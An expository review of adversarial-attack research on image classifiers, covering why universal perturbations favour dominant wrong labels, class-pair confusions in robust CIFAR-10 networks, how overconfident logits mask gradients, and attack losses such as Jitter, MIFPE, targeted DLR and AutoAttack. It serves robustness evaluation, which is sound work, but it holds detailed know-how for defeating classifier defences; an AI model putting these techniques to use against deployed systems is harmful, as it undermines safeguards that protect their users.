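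The graph doesn't show how many pictures received each dominant label. *NAG* (2017), which trains a network to generate universal patterns, reports that under the original method 173 of the 1,000 classes accounted for 95% of the predicted labels. The predictions were far from evenly spread, though they still covered many classes. The count seems to include pictures that kept their correct label. If so, the wrong labels alone are more concentrated than this figure suggests.

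The attack in *Almost for Free* (2026) passes every picture through the same small image filter, optimized on 1,000 examples without a target class. With a mild filter, 39.1% of the successful attacks on a ResNet ended in "window screen", compared with 0.1% if the labels were spread evenly. With a stronger filter, the most common label was "swing", at 20.1%, and none of the five most common labels matched the mild filter's top five. The most common label therefore depends on the attack as well as the network.

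### Why a shared pattern favours one class

In a linear classifier, concentration follows from the arithmetic. Adding $v$ to a picture changes the logit of class $j$ from $z_j$ to

$$z_j + w_j \cdot v$$

The added term is the same for every picture. In the two-pixel classifier with weights (0, 0) for cat, (1, 0) for dog and (0, 4) for lorry, brightening both pixels by one adds 0 to the cat logit, 1 to the dog logit and 4 to the lorry logit. A cat picture with logits of 1.0, 0.2 and −1.2 moves to 1.0, 1.2 and 2.8. A dog picture with logits of 1.0, 1.2 and −1.2 moves to 1.0, 2.2 and 2.8. The classifier now labels both pictures as lorries, and pictures of lorries keep their label.

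Deep networks behave in roughly this way along some directions. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, used the curvature of the decision boundaries to find directions associated with each class. On CIFAR-10, adding a faint diamond-shaped striping made the network classify a deer as a frog, and it had much the same effect on other pictures. The class's score was approximately the sum of a term for the position along the direction and a term for the rest of the picture. But they chose the class before they looked for the direction, so their result does not explain which class an untargeted search will favour.

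*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) compares VGG-19's logits for a photograph, a universal perturbation and the sum of the two. The logits for the sum resembled those for the perturbation more than those for the photograph. This effect was strong when the perturbation targeted "sea lion" and weaker when it was untargeted. With a PGD perturbation made for one photograph, the logits for the sum were closer to the photograph's. The main analysis used a single photograph, but it suggests that universal perturbations and attacks on individual images work differently. *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* (Zhang, 2021) extends the comparison to averages over many attacked images and describes the dominant label as a "pseudo-target class" that emerges from the optimization.

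### Testing the explanations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, but did not test the idea. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano tested it in *Analysis of dominant classes in universal adversarial perturbations* (2022), using audio instead of images. Their small network sorted one-second recordings into 12 classes: ten spoken commands, "silence" and "unknown". They built ten universal perturbations with a version of the original algorithm. "Left", "unknown" or both dominated in nine of the ten.

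They then classified a million random inputs, and the network labelled every one "silence", which never became a dominant class. The total volume of input space a class occupies therefore can't explain dominance in this network. But random inputs are almost all noise, so the test reveals little about the space close to real recordings, where small perturbations stay.

Vadillo and colleagues also barred the algorithm from moving toward "left". "Unknown" then dominated in nine of ten runs. When they barred both classes, "up" dominated in seven runs, "right" in two and "go" in one. The average share of recordings fooled fell only from 37.9% to 33.8%. Some class dominated every time, as we would expect from the linear example, because a shared pattern has to raise some class's score more than the others.

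Their explanation is that a network is more sensitive to the features of some classes than others. To test it, they optimized perturbations solely so that the network would confidently recognize the perturbation itself as a given class. When added to recordings, the perturbations for "left" and "unknown" changed 32.6% and 30.3% of the labels on average, while those for the other ten classes changed between 16.9% and 25.5%. "Up" came third, which fits the finding that it became more frequent once the first two were excluded, but "stop" was almost level with it and never dominated. Sensitivity therefore predicts the most frequent wrong classes well, but the next most frequent only roughly. It also doesn't explain why a network is more sensitive to "left" than to "stop".

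In the original image study, the smallest changes that fooled a network on different pictures had much in common. A random pattern built from their 100 most important shared directions fooled nearly 38% of new pictures, against 10% for a random pattern of the same size. Vadillo and colleagues extracted such directions from DeepFool attacks on individual recordings, after converting the sound to frequency features. On average, each of the first 50 directions fooled the network on 56.3% of recordings, and 42 of the 50 sent at least half of the errors to "left" or "unknown". Only 16 of 50 directions extracted from random noise did so. The attacks on single recordings thus already leaned toward the dominant classes, and the universal algorithm added up their shared directions.

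Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how evenly activity is spread over the neurons in each layer. Universal perturbations made it less even, most clearly in the deep layers. They interpreted this as a few features dominating the prediction. They then retrained seven networks to correctly classify inputs that produce such uneven activity. On average, the share of perturbed images classified as the attacker's chosen class fell from 79% to 3%. This supports the idea of dominant features, but because the attacker chose the class in every case, the experiment cannot show why an untargeted perturbation leads to one wrong label rather than another.

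*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers a reason for the swaps between similar classes. If a network has to represent its classes in fewer dimensions than there are classes, their representations overlap, and raising one class's score changes others. An attack that changed the network's prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", in a pattern predictable from the overlaps. Classes with shared visual features overlapped in similar ways each time the researchers trained the network. The effect weakened as the number of dimensions approached the number of classes. Because the attacks targeted individual images, the result helps to explain which wrong classes' scores rise together, but not why one perturbation gives thousands of different images the same label.

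## Nineteen robust CIFAR-10 models and the Jitter loss

Attacks also favour certain wrong classes on networks built to resist them. These networks usually come from adversarial training, in which an attack such as PGD alters the training pictures and the network learns to classify them correctly. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) attacked 19 robust CIFAR-10 networks, recorded the wrong labels, and designed a new loss to make those labels more varied.

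The attacks ran for 100 steps and could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. They used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The analysis of wrong labels used Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, which divides the margin by a gap between sorted logits, so multiplying every logit by the same number doesn't change the loss.

### Which classes trade places

A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Schwinn and colleagues averaged the matrices of successful attacks over the models. Only a few entries in the averaged matrix were large, and it was nearly symmetric. The models mostly misclassified cats as dogs, and dogs as cats. They also confused cars with trucks, planes with ships, and deer with both frogs and birds. Some of these pairs are close in meaning, while others, such as planes and ships, tend to have similar backgrounds.

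This concentration differs from that of universal perturbations, which push images from many classes toward the same dominant labels. Here, most classes have their own partner class.

Cross-entropy can't have caused these pairs, because the attacks used DLR. Like the margin loss, DLR compares the true class with the highest-scoring wrong class, so pairs will appear if dog is usually the highest-scoring wrong class for pictures of cats. Concentration is therefore not specific to cross-entropy. When the same researchers later extended their work to 30 models, DLR attacks produced less varied wrong labels than cross-entropy attacks did.

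Some classes were also much easier to attack than others. Excluding two networks with almost no robustness left 17, which under attack all classified 3,319 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly and all misclassified another 2,471. Many pictures in the first group showed planes, cars, horses, ships or trucks, while birds, cats, deer and dogs made up most of the second. A few of the misclassified pictures were ambiguous even before the attack, such as a golf cart labelled "car" that every network classified as a truck under attack.

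### Features that classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) describe a possible source of such pairs in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a network can use wheels as evidence for either class. Wei et al. call shared features like this cross-class features.

To measure them, they used the fact that a network's last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features. For each attacked picture, they listed how much every feature contributed to the logit of the picture's class, then averaged the lists within each class. If the average lists for car and truck are similar, the network relies on the same features for both. Their score adds up the cosine similarities over all pairs of different classes, ignoring negative values. With ten classes, it can't exceed 90.

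In one CIFAR-10 run, the score was 16.7 after ten passes through the training data. It was 25.6 when the network was most robust and classified 47.8% of attacked test pictures correctly. By the end of training, the score had dropped to 9.0 and robust accuracy to 42.5%. Networks with ordinary training scored much lower than robust ones, but Wei and colleagues used unaltered pictures to score the ordinary networks.

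They explain the late drop by noting that wheels in a picture of a car also raise the truck logit, which adds to the training loss. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels, but it then loses evidence that distinguishes cars from every class except trucks. They prove a version of this for a linear classifier with three classes, where each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. In this setting, adversarial training discards the shared features once the allowed perturbation passes a threshold, even though using them makes a correct answer under attack more likely.

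A shared feature could create a pair. Suppose, for example, that wheels add 2 to the logits of both car and truck, and the shape of the roof adds 1 to car alone. A picture of a car then has logits of 3 for car, 2 for truck and 0 for cat. Because the wheels raise car and truck equally, an attack has to close a gap of only 1 to reach truck, compared with 3 to reach cat. The same reasoning applies to pictures of trucks, which would explain the symmetry.

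The link to the confusion pairs is still an inference, because Wei and colleagues measured features rather than wrong labels. If the inference is right, a smaller share of errors should fall within these pairs late in training, when the network relies less on shared features.

### How overconfidence hides the gradient

Standard PGD with cross-entropy loss overestimated the robust accuracy of four of the 19 networks by more than seven percentage points, compared with stronger attacks. All four had unusually high or low confidence. The networks of Mustafa and colleagues and of Ding and colleagues had an average confidence of 0.948, compared with 0.666 for typical networks. The other two, by Jin and Rinard and by Pang and colleagues, never gave any class a probability above 0.51.

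High confidence causes numerical problems because computers store numbers with limited precision. A 32-bit floating-point number can be as small as about $10^{-45}$, but just below 1 the representable numbers are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. Multiplying the cat picture's logits of 1.0, 0.2 and −1.2 by a constant changes the cross-entropy gradient on them as follows.

| Logits multiplied by | Cat | Dog | Lorry |
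|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 10 | −0.0003 | 0.0003 | $3 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 50 | 0 | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a multiplier of 50, the gap between cat and dog is 40. Software usually subtracts the largest logit before applying softmax, so cat contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the sum and dog contributes $e^{-40}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, their sum rounds to exactly 1. Cat's probability is therefore 1, the loss is 0, and the gradient no longer lowers cat's logit, although it still raises dog's very slightly. With a multiplier of 200, dog's contribution is $e^{-160}$, which is too small to store and becomes zero. The whole gradient is then zero, so PGD leaves the picture unchanged.

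Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a network by Atzmon and colleagues. The network classified 81.30% of ordinary test images correctly, 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack, and only 40.22% under a combination of attacks. Nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, but PGD began to work when Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction. The network's apparent robustness had come largely from the size of its logits.

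Text classifiers can produce the same illusion. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) changed only the temperature of a film-review classifier. Under one attack that replaces words, its accuracy was 20% at the normal temperature, 59% when they made it extremely confident and 25% when they made it extremely unsure. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 89% in all three cases. Overconfidence also hindered an attack that sees only the model's inputs and outputs, so the effect isn't limited to attacks that compute gradients. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared when Raina and colleagues recalibrated the models.

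### Why underconfidence also hinders attacks

No values round to zero when the probabilities are nearly equal, and PGD ignores the size of the gradient anyway. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that attacks struggle because the loss hardly changes from one step to the next.

Another possible reason is that low confidence acts like a high temperature, so cross-entropy pushes almost equally toward all the wrong classes. Dividing the push this way makes it harder to fool a robust network with a small pixel budget. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, similarly criticize cross-entropy in general for exploring many directions at once without concentrating well on the best one.

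The network of Pang and colleagues fits this account. Its accuracy was 61.62% under cross-entropy and 55.44% under the margin loss, which concentrates on one rival class. Jin and Rinard's network fits less well, because its accuracy was still 47.78% under the margin loss but only 21.33% under DLR. Both losses focus on the leading rival, but only DLR adjusts for the scale of the logits, so small logits must also hinder attacks in some other way.

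### Rescaling cross-entropy

In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu traced the failures of cross-entropy to the gap between the two highest logits, $\Delta$. The term $e^{-\Delta}$ becomes zero when the gap exceeds about 17 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit, and 744 in 64-bit. On the network of Atzmon and colleagues, the gaps reached the thousands.

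Yu and Xu then rescaled the logits before every step so that the gap always had the same value, and tried many values. The attack worked best with a gap of about 1 and got worse in both directions. Their loss, MIFPE (short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), applies cross-entropy to the rescaled logits:

$$\mathrm{MIFPE} = \mathrm{CE}\left(\frac{z}{\Delta},\, y\right)$$

The attack treats $\Delta$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. In the cat example the gap is 0.8, so the logits become 1.25, 0.25 and −1.5. These values would be the same if the network's original logits were 200 times larger. MIFPE lowered the measured robust accuracy of Atzmon and colleagues' network from 79.12% to 40.06%, and that of Pang and colleagues' network from 61.43% to 53.85%.

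Numbers that become zero clearly explain the failures at large gaps. For small gaps, Yu and Xu blame rounding error, but their test casts doubt on this. They repeated the attacks in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and found much the same pattern each time. If rounding were the main problem, the far finer rounding of 64-bit arithmetic should have helped.

Temperature accounts for the pattern even if rounding error plays no part. Shrinking the gap to well below 1 makes the rivals' weights nearly equal, as in an underconfident network. MIFPE has the opposite effect near the decision boundary. Suppose dog is within 0.1 of cat and 1.4 ahead of lorry. Dividing by 0.1 increases dog's lead over lorry to 14, which gives dog nearly all of the rivals' weight. The attack then behaves like a margin attack where the label is about to change. Temperature and rounding error both predict what Yu and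 Xu saw on one network, where cross-entropy attacks approached the boundary within a few steps and then stalled, while MIFPE attacks crossed it.

In 2025, Yu and colleagues replaced the fixed gap of 1 with a gap $t$ that the attack recalculates at every step. While the classifier is still right, they choose $t$ to maximize

$$\frac{t}{\Delta}\left(1 - p_y\right)$$

where $p_y$ is the true class's probability after rescaling. This makes the gradient's main term as large as possible compared with a rounding error of fixed size. The best value is about 1.28 when there are only two classes, and about 1.1 for the cat picture. Since both are close to 1, the new loss, T-MIFPE, could hardly differ much from the old one. On the most robust CIFAR-10 network they tested, it lowered accuracy from 65.96% to 65.95%, and they call the gains over MIFPE modest.

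### Building the Jitter loss

Schwinn and colleagues wanted a loss that copes with logits of any size and also reaches more of the wrong classes. They began by dividing the logits by the largest absolute logit and multiplying by a constant $\alpha$, which they set to 10, before applying softmax:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\alpha\, \frac{z}{\max_i |z_i|}\right)$$

For the cat picture, the rescaled logits are 8.3, 1.7 and −10. Rescaling shrinks very large logits and enlarges very small ones, which removes both kinds of extreme confidence. For many networks it also lowers the temperature. In this example, dog's lead over lorry rises from 1.4 to 11.7, so dog, the leading wrong class, gets an even larger share of the weight.

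They then replaced cross-entropy with the Euclidean distance between the probabilities and the one-hot label $Y$:

$$\lVert \hat{p} - Y \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{p}_i - Y_i)^2}$$

Unlike cross-entropy, this distance depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong classes. When cat has a probability of 0.40, the distance is 0.79 if dog has 0.50 and lorry 0.10, but only 0.73 if each has 0.30. The distance is larger when one wrong class has most of the remaining probability, which by itself would push attacks toward a single wrong class rather than a variety of them.

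The variety is meant to come from noise. At each step the attack adds a random number $n_i$, drawn from a normal distribution, to every output probability:

$$\lVert \hat{p} + n - Y \rVert_2$$

This example leaves out the rescaling and uses the original probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. Without noise, the distance loss raises dog's logit about eight times as strongly as lorry's. If the noise subtracts 0.15 from dog and adds 0.20 to lorry, the ratio falls to about three. The attack draws new noise at the next step, which may raise the ratio again. Adding noise to the wrong classes' probabilities would have no effect under cross-entropy, because that loss uses only the true class's probability. Even with the distance loss, noise has little effect on a wrong class whose probability is almost zero, because the softmax output barely changes when that class's logit changes.

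The last part of the loss shrinks the perturbation. Once the model mislabels the picture, the attack divides the loss by the size of the perturbation. It keeps a smaller perturbation only if the label is still wrong, so this can't reduce the success rate. The average Euclidean size of the perturbations was 0.19 with Jitter, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 with the other losses.

### Results on the nineteen networks

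With Auto-PGD and 100 steps, Jitter gave the lowest robust accuracy on all 19 networks. The table shows the four networks with unusual confidence and the most robust one.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues (overconfident) | 19.12% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Ding and colleagues (overconfident) | 50.13% | 51.07% | 51.29% | 47.85% |
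| Jin and Rinard (underconfident) | 52.33% | 47.78% | 21.33% | 7.54% |
| Pang and colleagues (underconfident) | 61.62% | 55.44% | 56.28% | 54.48% |
| Most robust of the 19 | 65.69% | 63.75% | 63.92% | 63.31% |

Jin and Rinard's network is an outlier. Jitter beat the next-best loss on it by nearly 14 percentage points, but the median advantage over all 19 networks was only about half a point. Schwinn and colleagues tuned Jitter's noise level separately for each network, using 100 images, while the other losses had nothing to tune. This may explain a little of Jitter's advantage.

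DLR was weaker than Jitter on every network, even when DLR had five restarts of 200 steps each and Jitter had a single run of 100 steps. On Jin and Rinard's network, the longer attack reduced accuracy to 12.43% with DLR and 1.03% with Jitter.

### Scale or diversity?

Schwinn and colleagues added the parts of Jitter one at a time on Jin and Rinard's network. Attacking with plain cross-entropy left 52.34% of the images correctly classified, and rescaling the logits reduced this to 18.29%. Switching to the Euclidean distance reduced it only slightly, to 18.13%, and adding noise reduced it to 7.54%. Rescaling accounts for about three quarters of the improvement and noise for most of the rest. These proportions may differ on other networks, because they chose one on which the scale of the logits was an extreme problem.

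MIFPE offers a broader test because it rescales the logits without adding noise. Yu and Xu tested it on 13 of the 19 networks, and it gave a lower accuracy than Jitter on 11 of them. On the network of Pang and colleagues, for example, accuracy was 53.85% under MIFPE and 54.48% under Jitter. On the two exceptions, Yu and Xu allowed slightly smaller perturbations. The two groups used different versions of PGD, but their plain cross-entropy results on these networks differed by no more than about 0.4 points, so the comparison is reasonably fair. It suggests that a good choice of scale can achieve as much as Jitter on most networks without deliberately diversifying the wrong labels.

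Noise did help on the network of Ding and colleagues, where the Euclidean distance without noise was more than three points weaker than Jitter. DLR attacks on this network never succeeded on pictures of cars or trucks. Jitter attacks did, and they produced many more combinations of true and wrong class. However, Schwinn and colleagues counted a combination even if it occurred only once, so most errors could still fall in the same few combinations. An attack that fools more pictures will also tend to produce more combinations.

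It is also unclear whether the variety caused the extra successes. Noise makes an attack explore, which could help it find a better route even to the original rival. On the same network, Schwinn and colleagues followed the straight line from each original picture to its attacked version. With cross-entropy, the average margin loss rose from the start and became positive 42% of the way along. With Jitter, it stayed flat at first and became positive only at 63%, so Jitter had found directions that looked unpromising near the original picture. When the researchers later added noise to the margin and DLR losses, the wrong labels became about 50% more varied, and success rates rose or stayed the same. This confirms that noise can improve both variety and success, but it doesn't show that more variety leads to more success.

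### Later networks and attacks

Robust networks have improved since Schwinn and colleagues' study. The most robust of their 19 networks keeps an accuracy of 62.76% under the strongest known attacks. The top CIFAR-10 network in Xie and colleagues' 2024 comparison kept 71.10% under AutoAttack, now the standard test, which combines four attacks.

Scale still matters on newer networks. Xie and colleagues attacked the ten models then at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, using the same PGD procedure with different losses. Plain cross-entropy gave accuracies two to three points above AutoAttack's on nine of the models and 6.9 points above on the tenth. With MIFPE, the difference was below 0.3 points on those nine and 0.9 on the tenth, so rescaling cross-entropy closed at least 87% of the gap on every network. Xie and colleagues also proposed their own loss, the highest wrong-class probability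 minus the true-class probability. MIFPE beat it when both used plain PGD, but their complete two-stage attack did better than MIFPE. They did not test Jitter.

Even AutoAttack, the standard test, can overestimate robustness. The second-ranked network on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, had a robust accuracy of 44.78% under AutoAttack, but a later attack adapted to the network's design reduced this to 42.25%.

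On the network of Ding and colleagues, Jitter reduced accuracy to 47.85% in a run of normal length and to 43.62% in a longer one. AutoAttack, which also uses more computation, reduced it to 41.44%. It gets its variety by aiming at nine wrong classes one at a time, not by adding noise.

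## Attacking every class in turn: MultiTargeted and AutoAttack

Researchers measure robust accuracy by attacking every test picture and counting those that the model still classifies correctly. A failed attack doesn't prove that a picture is safe, because a better attack might have succeeded. The measured accuracy can therefore be too high but not too low. An attack can add to this error by settling early on a wrong class just beyond the allowed perturbation and missing another class within it.

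### A rival within reach

Gowal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a linear classifier that has three classes and a single input value. To put numbers on their example, suppose the input is one pixel of a cat picture, which the attacker may brighten or darken by up to one unit. The scores for dog and lorry both start 0.8 below the score for cat. Each unit of brightening narrows dog's gap by 0.5 and widens lorry's by 1, and darkening does the reverse. At the brightest setting, dog is still 0.3 behind cat, so the attacker can't make the classifier choose dog. Darkening the pixel by more than 0.8 units makes it choose lorry.

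The margin loss compares the true class with whichever wrong class currently scores highest. If the random start brightens the pixel even slightly, dog leads, and the attack keeps brightening until it hits the limit with the picture still labelled cat. If the start darkens the pixel, lorry leads and the attack succeeds. Each start has a 50% chance of success, so two restarts succeed with probability $1 - 0.5^2$, or 75%. Gowal and colleagues also show a harder case, in which only about 13% of starts lead to the reachable class, so two restarts succeed 25% of the time.

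Cross-entropy does better on these numbers because its gradient also depends on how fast each gap closes. The attack darkens the pixel unless dog's probability is more than twice lorry's, so starts up to 0.46 units brighter still succeed. In total, 73% of starts succeed. From the other 27%, the attack moves toward dog and fails, as the margin attack does.

### One run for each wrong class

The remedy that Gowal and colleagues propose, MultiTargeted, gives each wrong class $t$ its own run, which maximizes

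$$z_t - z_y$$

Here $t$ stays fixed for the whole run, whereas the margin loss can switch to a new leading rival at any step. The attack is still untargeted, because a run aimed at dog counts as a success if it produces lorry. In the one-pixel example, the run aimed at dog fails, but the run aimed at lorry darkens the pixel from any start and succeeds, so two restarts are always enough.

In a linear classifier, $z_t - z_y$ changes at a constant rate in every direction, so an attack that climbs it can't get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the best solution. The margin loss is the largest of several such differences. It has a valley wherever the largest difference switches from one wrong class to another, and an attack that starts on the wrong side climbs away from the best solution. Cross-entropy has a smoother valley of the same kind. Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted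 always finds the best attack on a linear classifier with one restart per wrong class, if the set of allowed changes is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). The proof also covers a network that is linear within the allowed range. For non-convex sets, they construct cases where ordinary PGD does better.

They also drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When at least one wrong class was reachable, ordinary PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time. It failed only when exactly one of the two wrong classes was reachable, and in those cases it succeeded 92.39% of the time. With more classes, PGD again did worse when fewer wrong classes were reachable. Good classifiers leave few wrong classes reachable, so this kind of failure exaggerates their robustness most.

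Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks the same number of gradient steps on real networks. The table includes a network trained on MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits) and one trained with TRADES (a variant of adversarial training).

| Network | Accuracy under ordinary PGD | Accuracy under MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
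| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 88.21% | 88.43% |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are about half a percentage point, even though ordinary PGD had 180 restarts of 1,000 steps each. By that point, more restarts no longer helped PGD, and MultiTargeted with one restart per class beat PGD with hundreds of restarts. This suggests that for some pictures almost no random start leads to the reachable class, as in the 25% example. But Gowal and colleagues didn't track which wrong class was leading during the runs, so the evidence that PGD commits to one class is indirect.

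The exception is MNIST, where many restarts with one loss work better than a few restarts per class. The MNIST network's logits are highly nonlinear in the input, so even a run aimed at the right class can get stuck at a local maximum. When Gowal and colleagues tested a smaller MNIST network that behaved more linearly, MultiTargeted again did better.

Missing a rival class can also distort comparisons between models. Gowal and colleagues attacked two ImageNet networks that differed mainly in that one had added "denoising" blocks. The network with the blocks looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were equally robust under MultiTargeted.

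### Auto-PGD and its step size

Croce and Hein wanted an attack that needs no tuning for each new defence. They found that when PGD uses a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few steps and the result depends heavily on the size chosen. Their Auto-PGD starts with large steps to explore the allowed range and shortens them when progress slows.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the allowed change, or 16 brightness levels when the limit is 8. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change at that check. After each halving, the attack returns to the picture with the highest loss so far. Every update also carries over a quarter of the previous move, which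 steadies the direction while the steps are large.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD matched or beat the best of the six on most networks. The networks' average accuracy under attack was 54.00% with Auto-PGD and 54.84% with the most reliable fixed-step version. Replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered the Auto-PGD average to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the step size.

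### The DLR loss

The DLR loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest logit, $z_{\pi_1}$, and the third highest, $z_{\pi_3}$:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

For the cat picture with logits of 1.0, 0.2 and −1.2, this is −0.8 / 2.2, or about −0.36. Adding 5 to every logit leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every logit by ten gives −8 / 22, which is the same number. Neither operation changes the predicted class or the loss. Cross-entropy and the margin loss also stay the same when every logit shifts by the same amount, but they change when the logits are rescaled.

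The denominator also affects the gradient on the rival classes. In the cat example, the DLR gradient on the logits of cat, dog and lorry is (−0.29, 0.45, −0.17), while the cross-entropy gradient is (−0.36, 0.29, 0.07). DLR therefore lowers the lorry logit, while cross-entropy raises it slightly. DLR favours the leading rival even more strongly than the margin loss does, which fits Schwinn and colleagues' finding that DLR attacks produced less varied wrong labels than cross-entropy attacks.

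To aim DLR at a chosen class $t$, Croce and Hein replaced the leading rival in the numerator with $t$. They also had to change the denominator. If $t$ is the third-ranked class and the picture is still correctly classified, the numerator and denominator are the same gap with opposite signs. The loss is then always −1 and gives the attack no direction. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids this:

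$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4}\right)}$$

Croce and Hein ran this loss against the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original picture, and compared it with untargeted DLR from five random starts. On 24 CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 8 brightness levels, robust accuracy was 0.5 to 12.5 percentage points lower under the targeted attack. The largest drop was from 48.41% to 35.93%. The comparison somewhat favors the targeted attack, which had nine runs instead of five, but extra restarts alone rarely lower accuracy this much. On six of nine MNIST networks the untargeted attack did better, in line with what Gowal and colleagues had found.

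### How AutoAttack scores a model

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with untargeted cross-entropy, once.
- Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, once for each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, also aimed at nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients.

Croce and Hein kept the cross-entropy attack untargeted partly because it worked best on defences that add randomness to the network. AutoAttack's four attacks fail on different networks. Across the networks Croce and Hein tested, targeted DLR was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, but cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59.

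A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if it survives all four attacks. For one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 56.64% under cross-entropy, 35.93% under targeted DLR, 35.41% under FAB and 61.30% under Square Attack. The AutoAttack score was 34.22%, lower than under any single attack. Of the 10,000 test pictures, 119 survived FAB but fell to at least one other attack.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one network, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13. Weak attacks had therefore made many published defences look much safer than they were. Commitment was only one of several reasons the attacks were weak, along with poor step sizes and vanishing gradients.

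The score doesn't include which wrong class each picture ended up in. A table of those classes wouldn't measure concentration on one class either, because the attacker chose most of the targets.

### The cost of many classes

Attacking every wrong class takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues therefore let MultiTargeted target only the highest-scoring wrong classes. On three of their four CIFAR-10 networks, targeting just the top two clearly beat ordinary PGD with the same number of steps, and two were also enough on all three of their ImageNet networks.

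AutoAttack always uses nine targets, so on ImageNet it never aims directly at the other 990 classes. This limit is necessary for FAB because the untargeted version needs the gradient of every class's logit at each step, which takes too much time and memory when there are hundreds of classes.

Even with this limit, AutoAttack is slow. Xie and colleagues timed it at 22,328 seconds on an ImageNet network, compared with 766 seconds for PGD with cross-entropy. They estimated that testing five networks on a million pictures with AutoAttack would take several months, so they ran it on a sample of 10,000 instead. Much of the later work has tried to get the benefit of many targets from a single run.

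### From cross-entropy to DLR

Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, use two losses in one untargeted run. Auto-PGD computes one gradient before its main loop. Their variant A uses cross-entropy for that gradient and DLR for the rest. Variant B swaps the two losses. Variant A+ adds a few extra steps to variant A before the ordinary DLR steps.

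The table gives their results for a CIFAR-100 network called WRN-28-10, which classifies 72.58% of unaltered pictures correctly.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.06% | 213 |
| Variant B (DLR, then cross-entropy) | 43.01% | 215 |
| DLR | 39.59% | 216 |
| Variant A (cross-entropy, then DLR) | 39.00% | 215 |
| Variant A+ | 38.94% | 215 |
| Targeted DLR | 38.81% | 1,241 |

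Changing a single gradient in variant A closed three quarters of the gap between DLR and the targeted attack. The size of Auto-PGD's first step helps to explain why. A step of 16 brightness levels takes a pixel to one edge of its range of plus or minus 8, wherever in that range it started. The signs of the first gradient therefore determine where the main loop begins, and the random start has almost no effect. DLR's first step would push toward the wrong class that already scores highest. Cross-entropy takes all 99 wrong classes into account, so its first step may reach a point where a different wrong class scores highest, and DLR can then push toward that one.

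The reverse order, variant B, is weaker mainly because it uses cross-entropy for every step after the first. It lowers accuracy only about one point further than an ordinary cross-entropy attack does. Those later steps raise many rival classes when they should be raising one of them above the true class. Al-Najjar and Jelasity give only an empirical reason, that cross-entropy works better at the start and DLR in the main phase.

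The extra steps in variant A+ maximize the negative of the targeted DLR loss for the tenth-ranked class. Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe this as pushing the picture away from that class. But the loss puts that class's logit in a ratio with other logits, and while the picture is still correctly classified, the gradient also lowers the true class, raises the third- and fourth-ranked classes and leaves the runner-up alone. The extra steps may therefore help by letting other wrong classes catch up with the runner-up before the attack settles on one.

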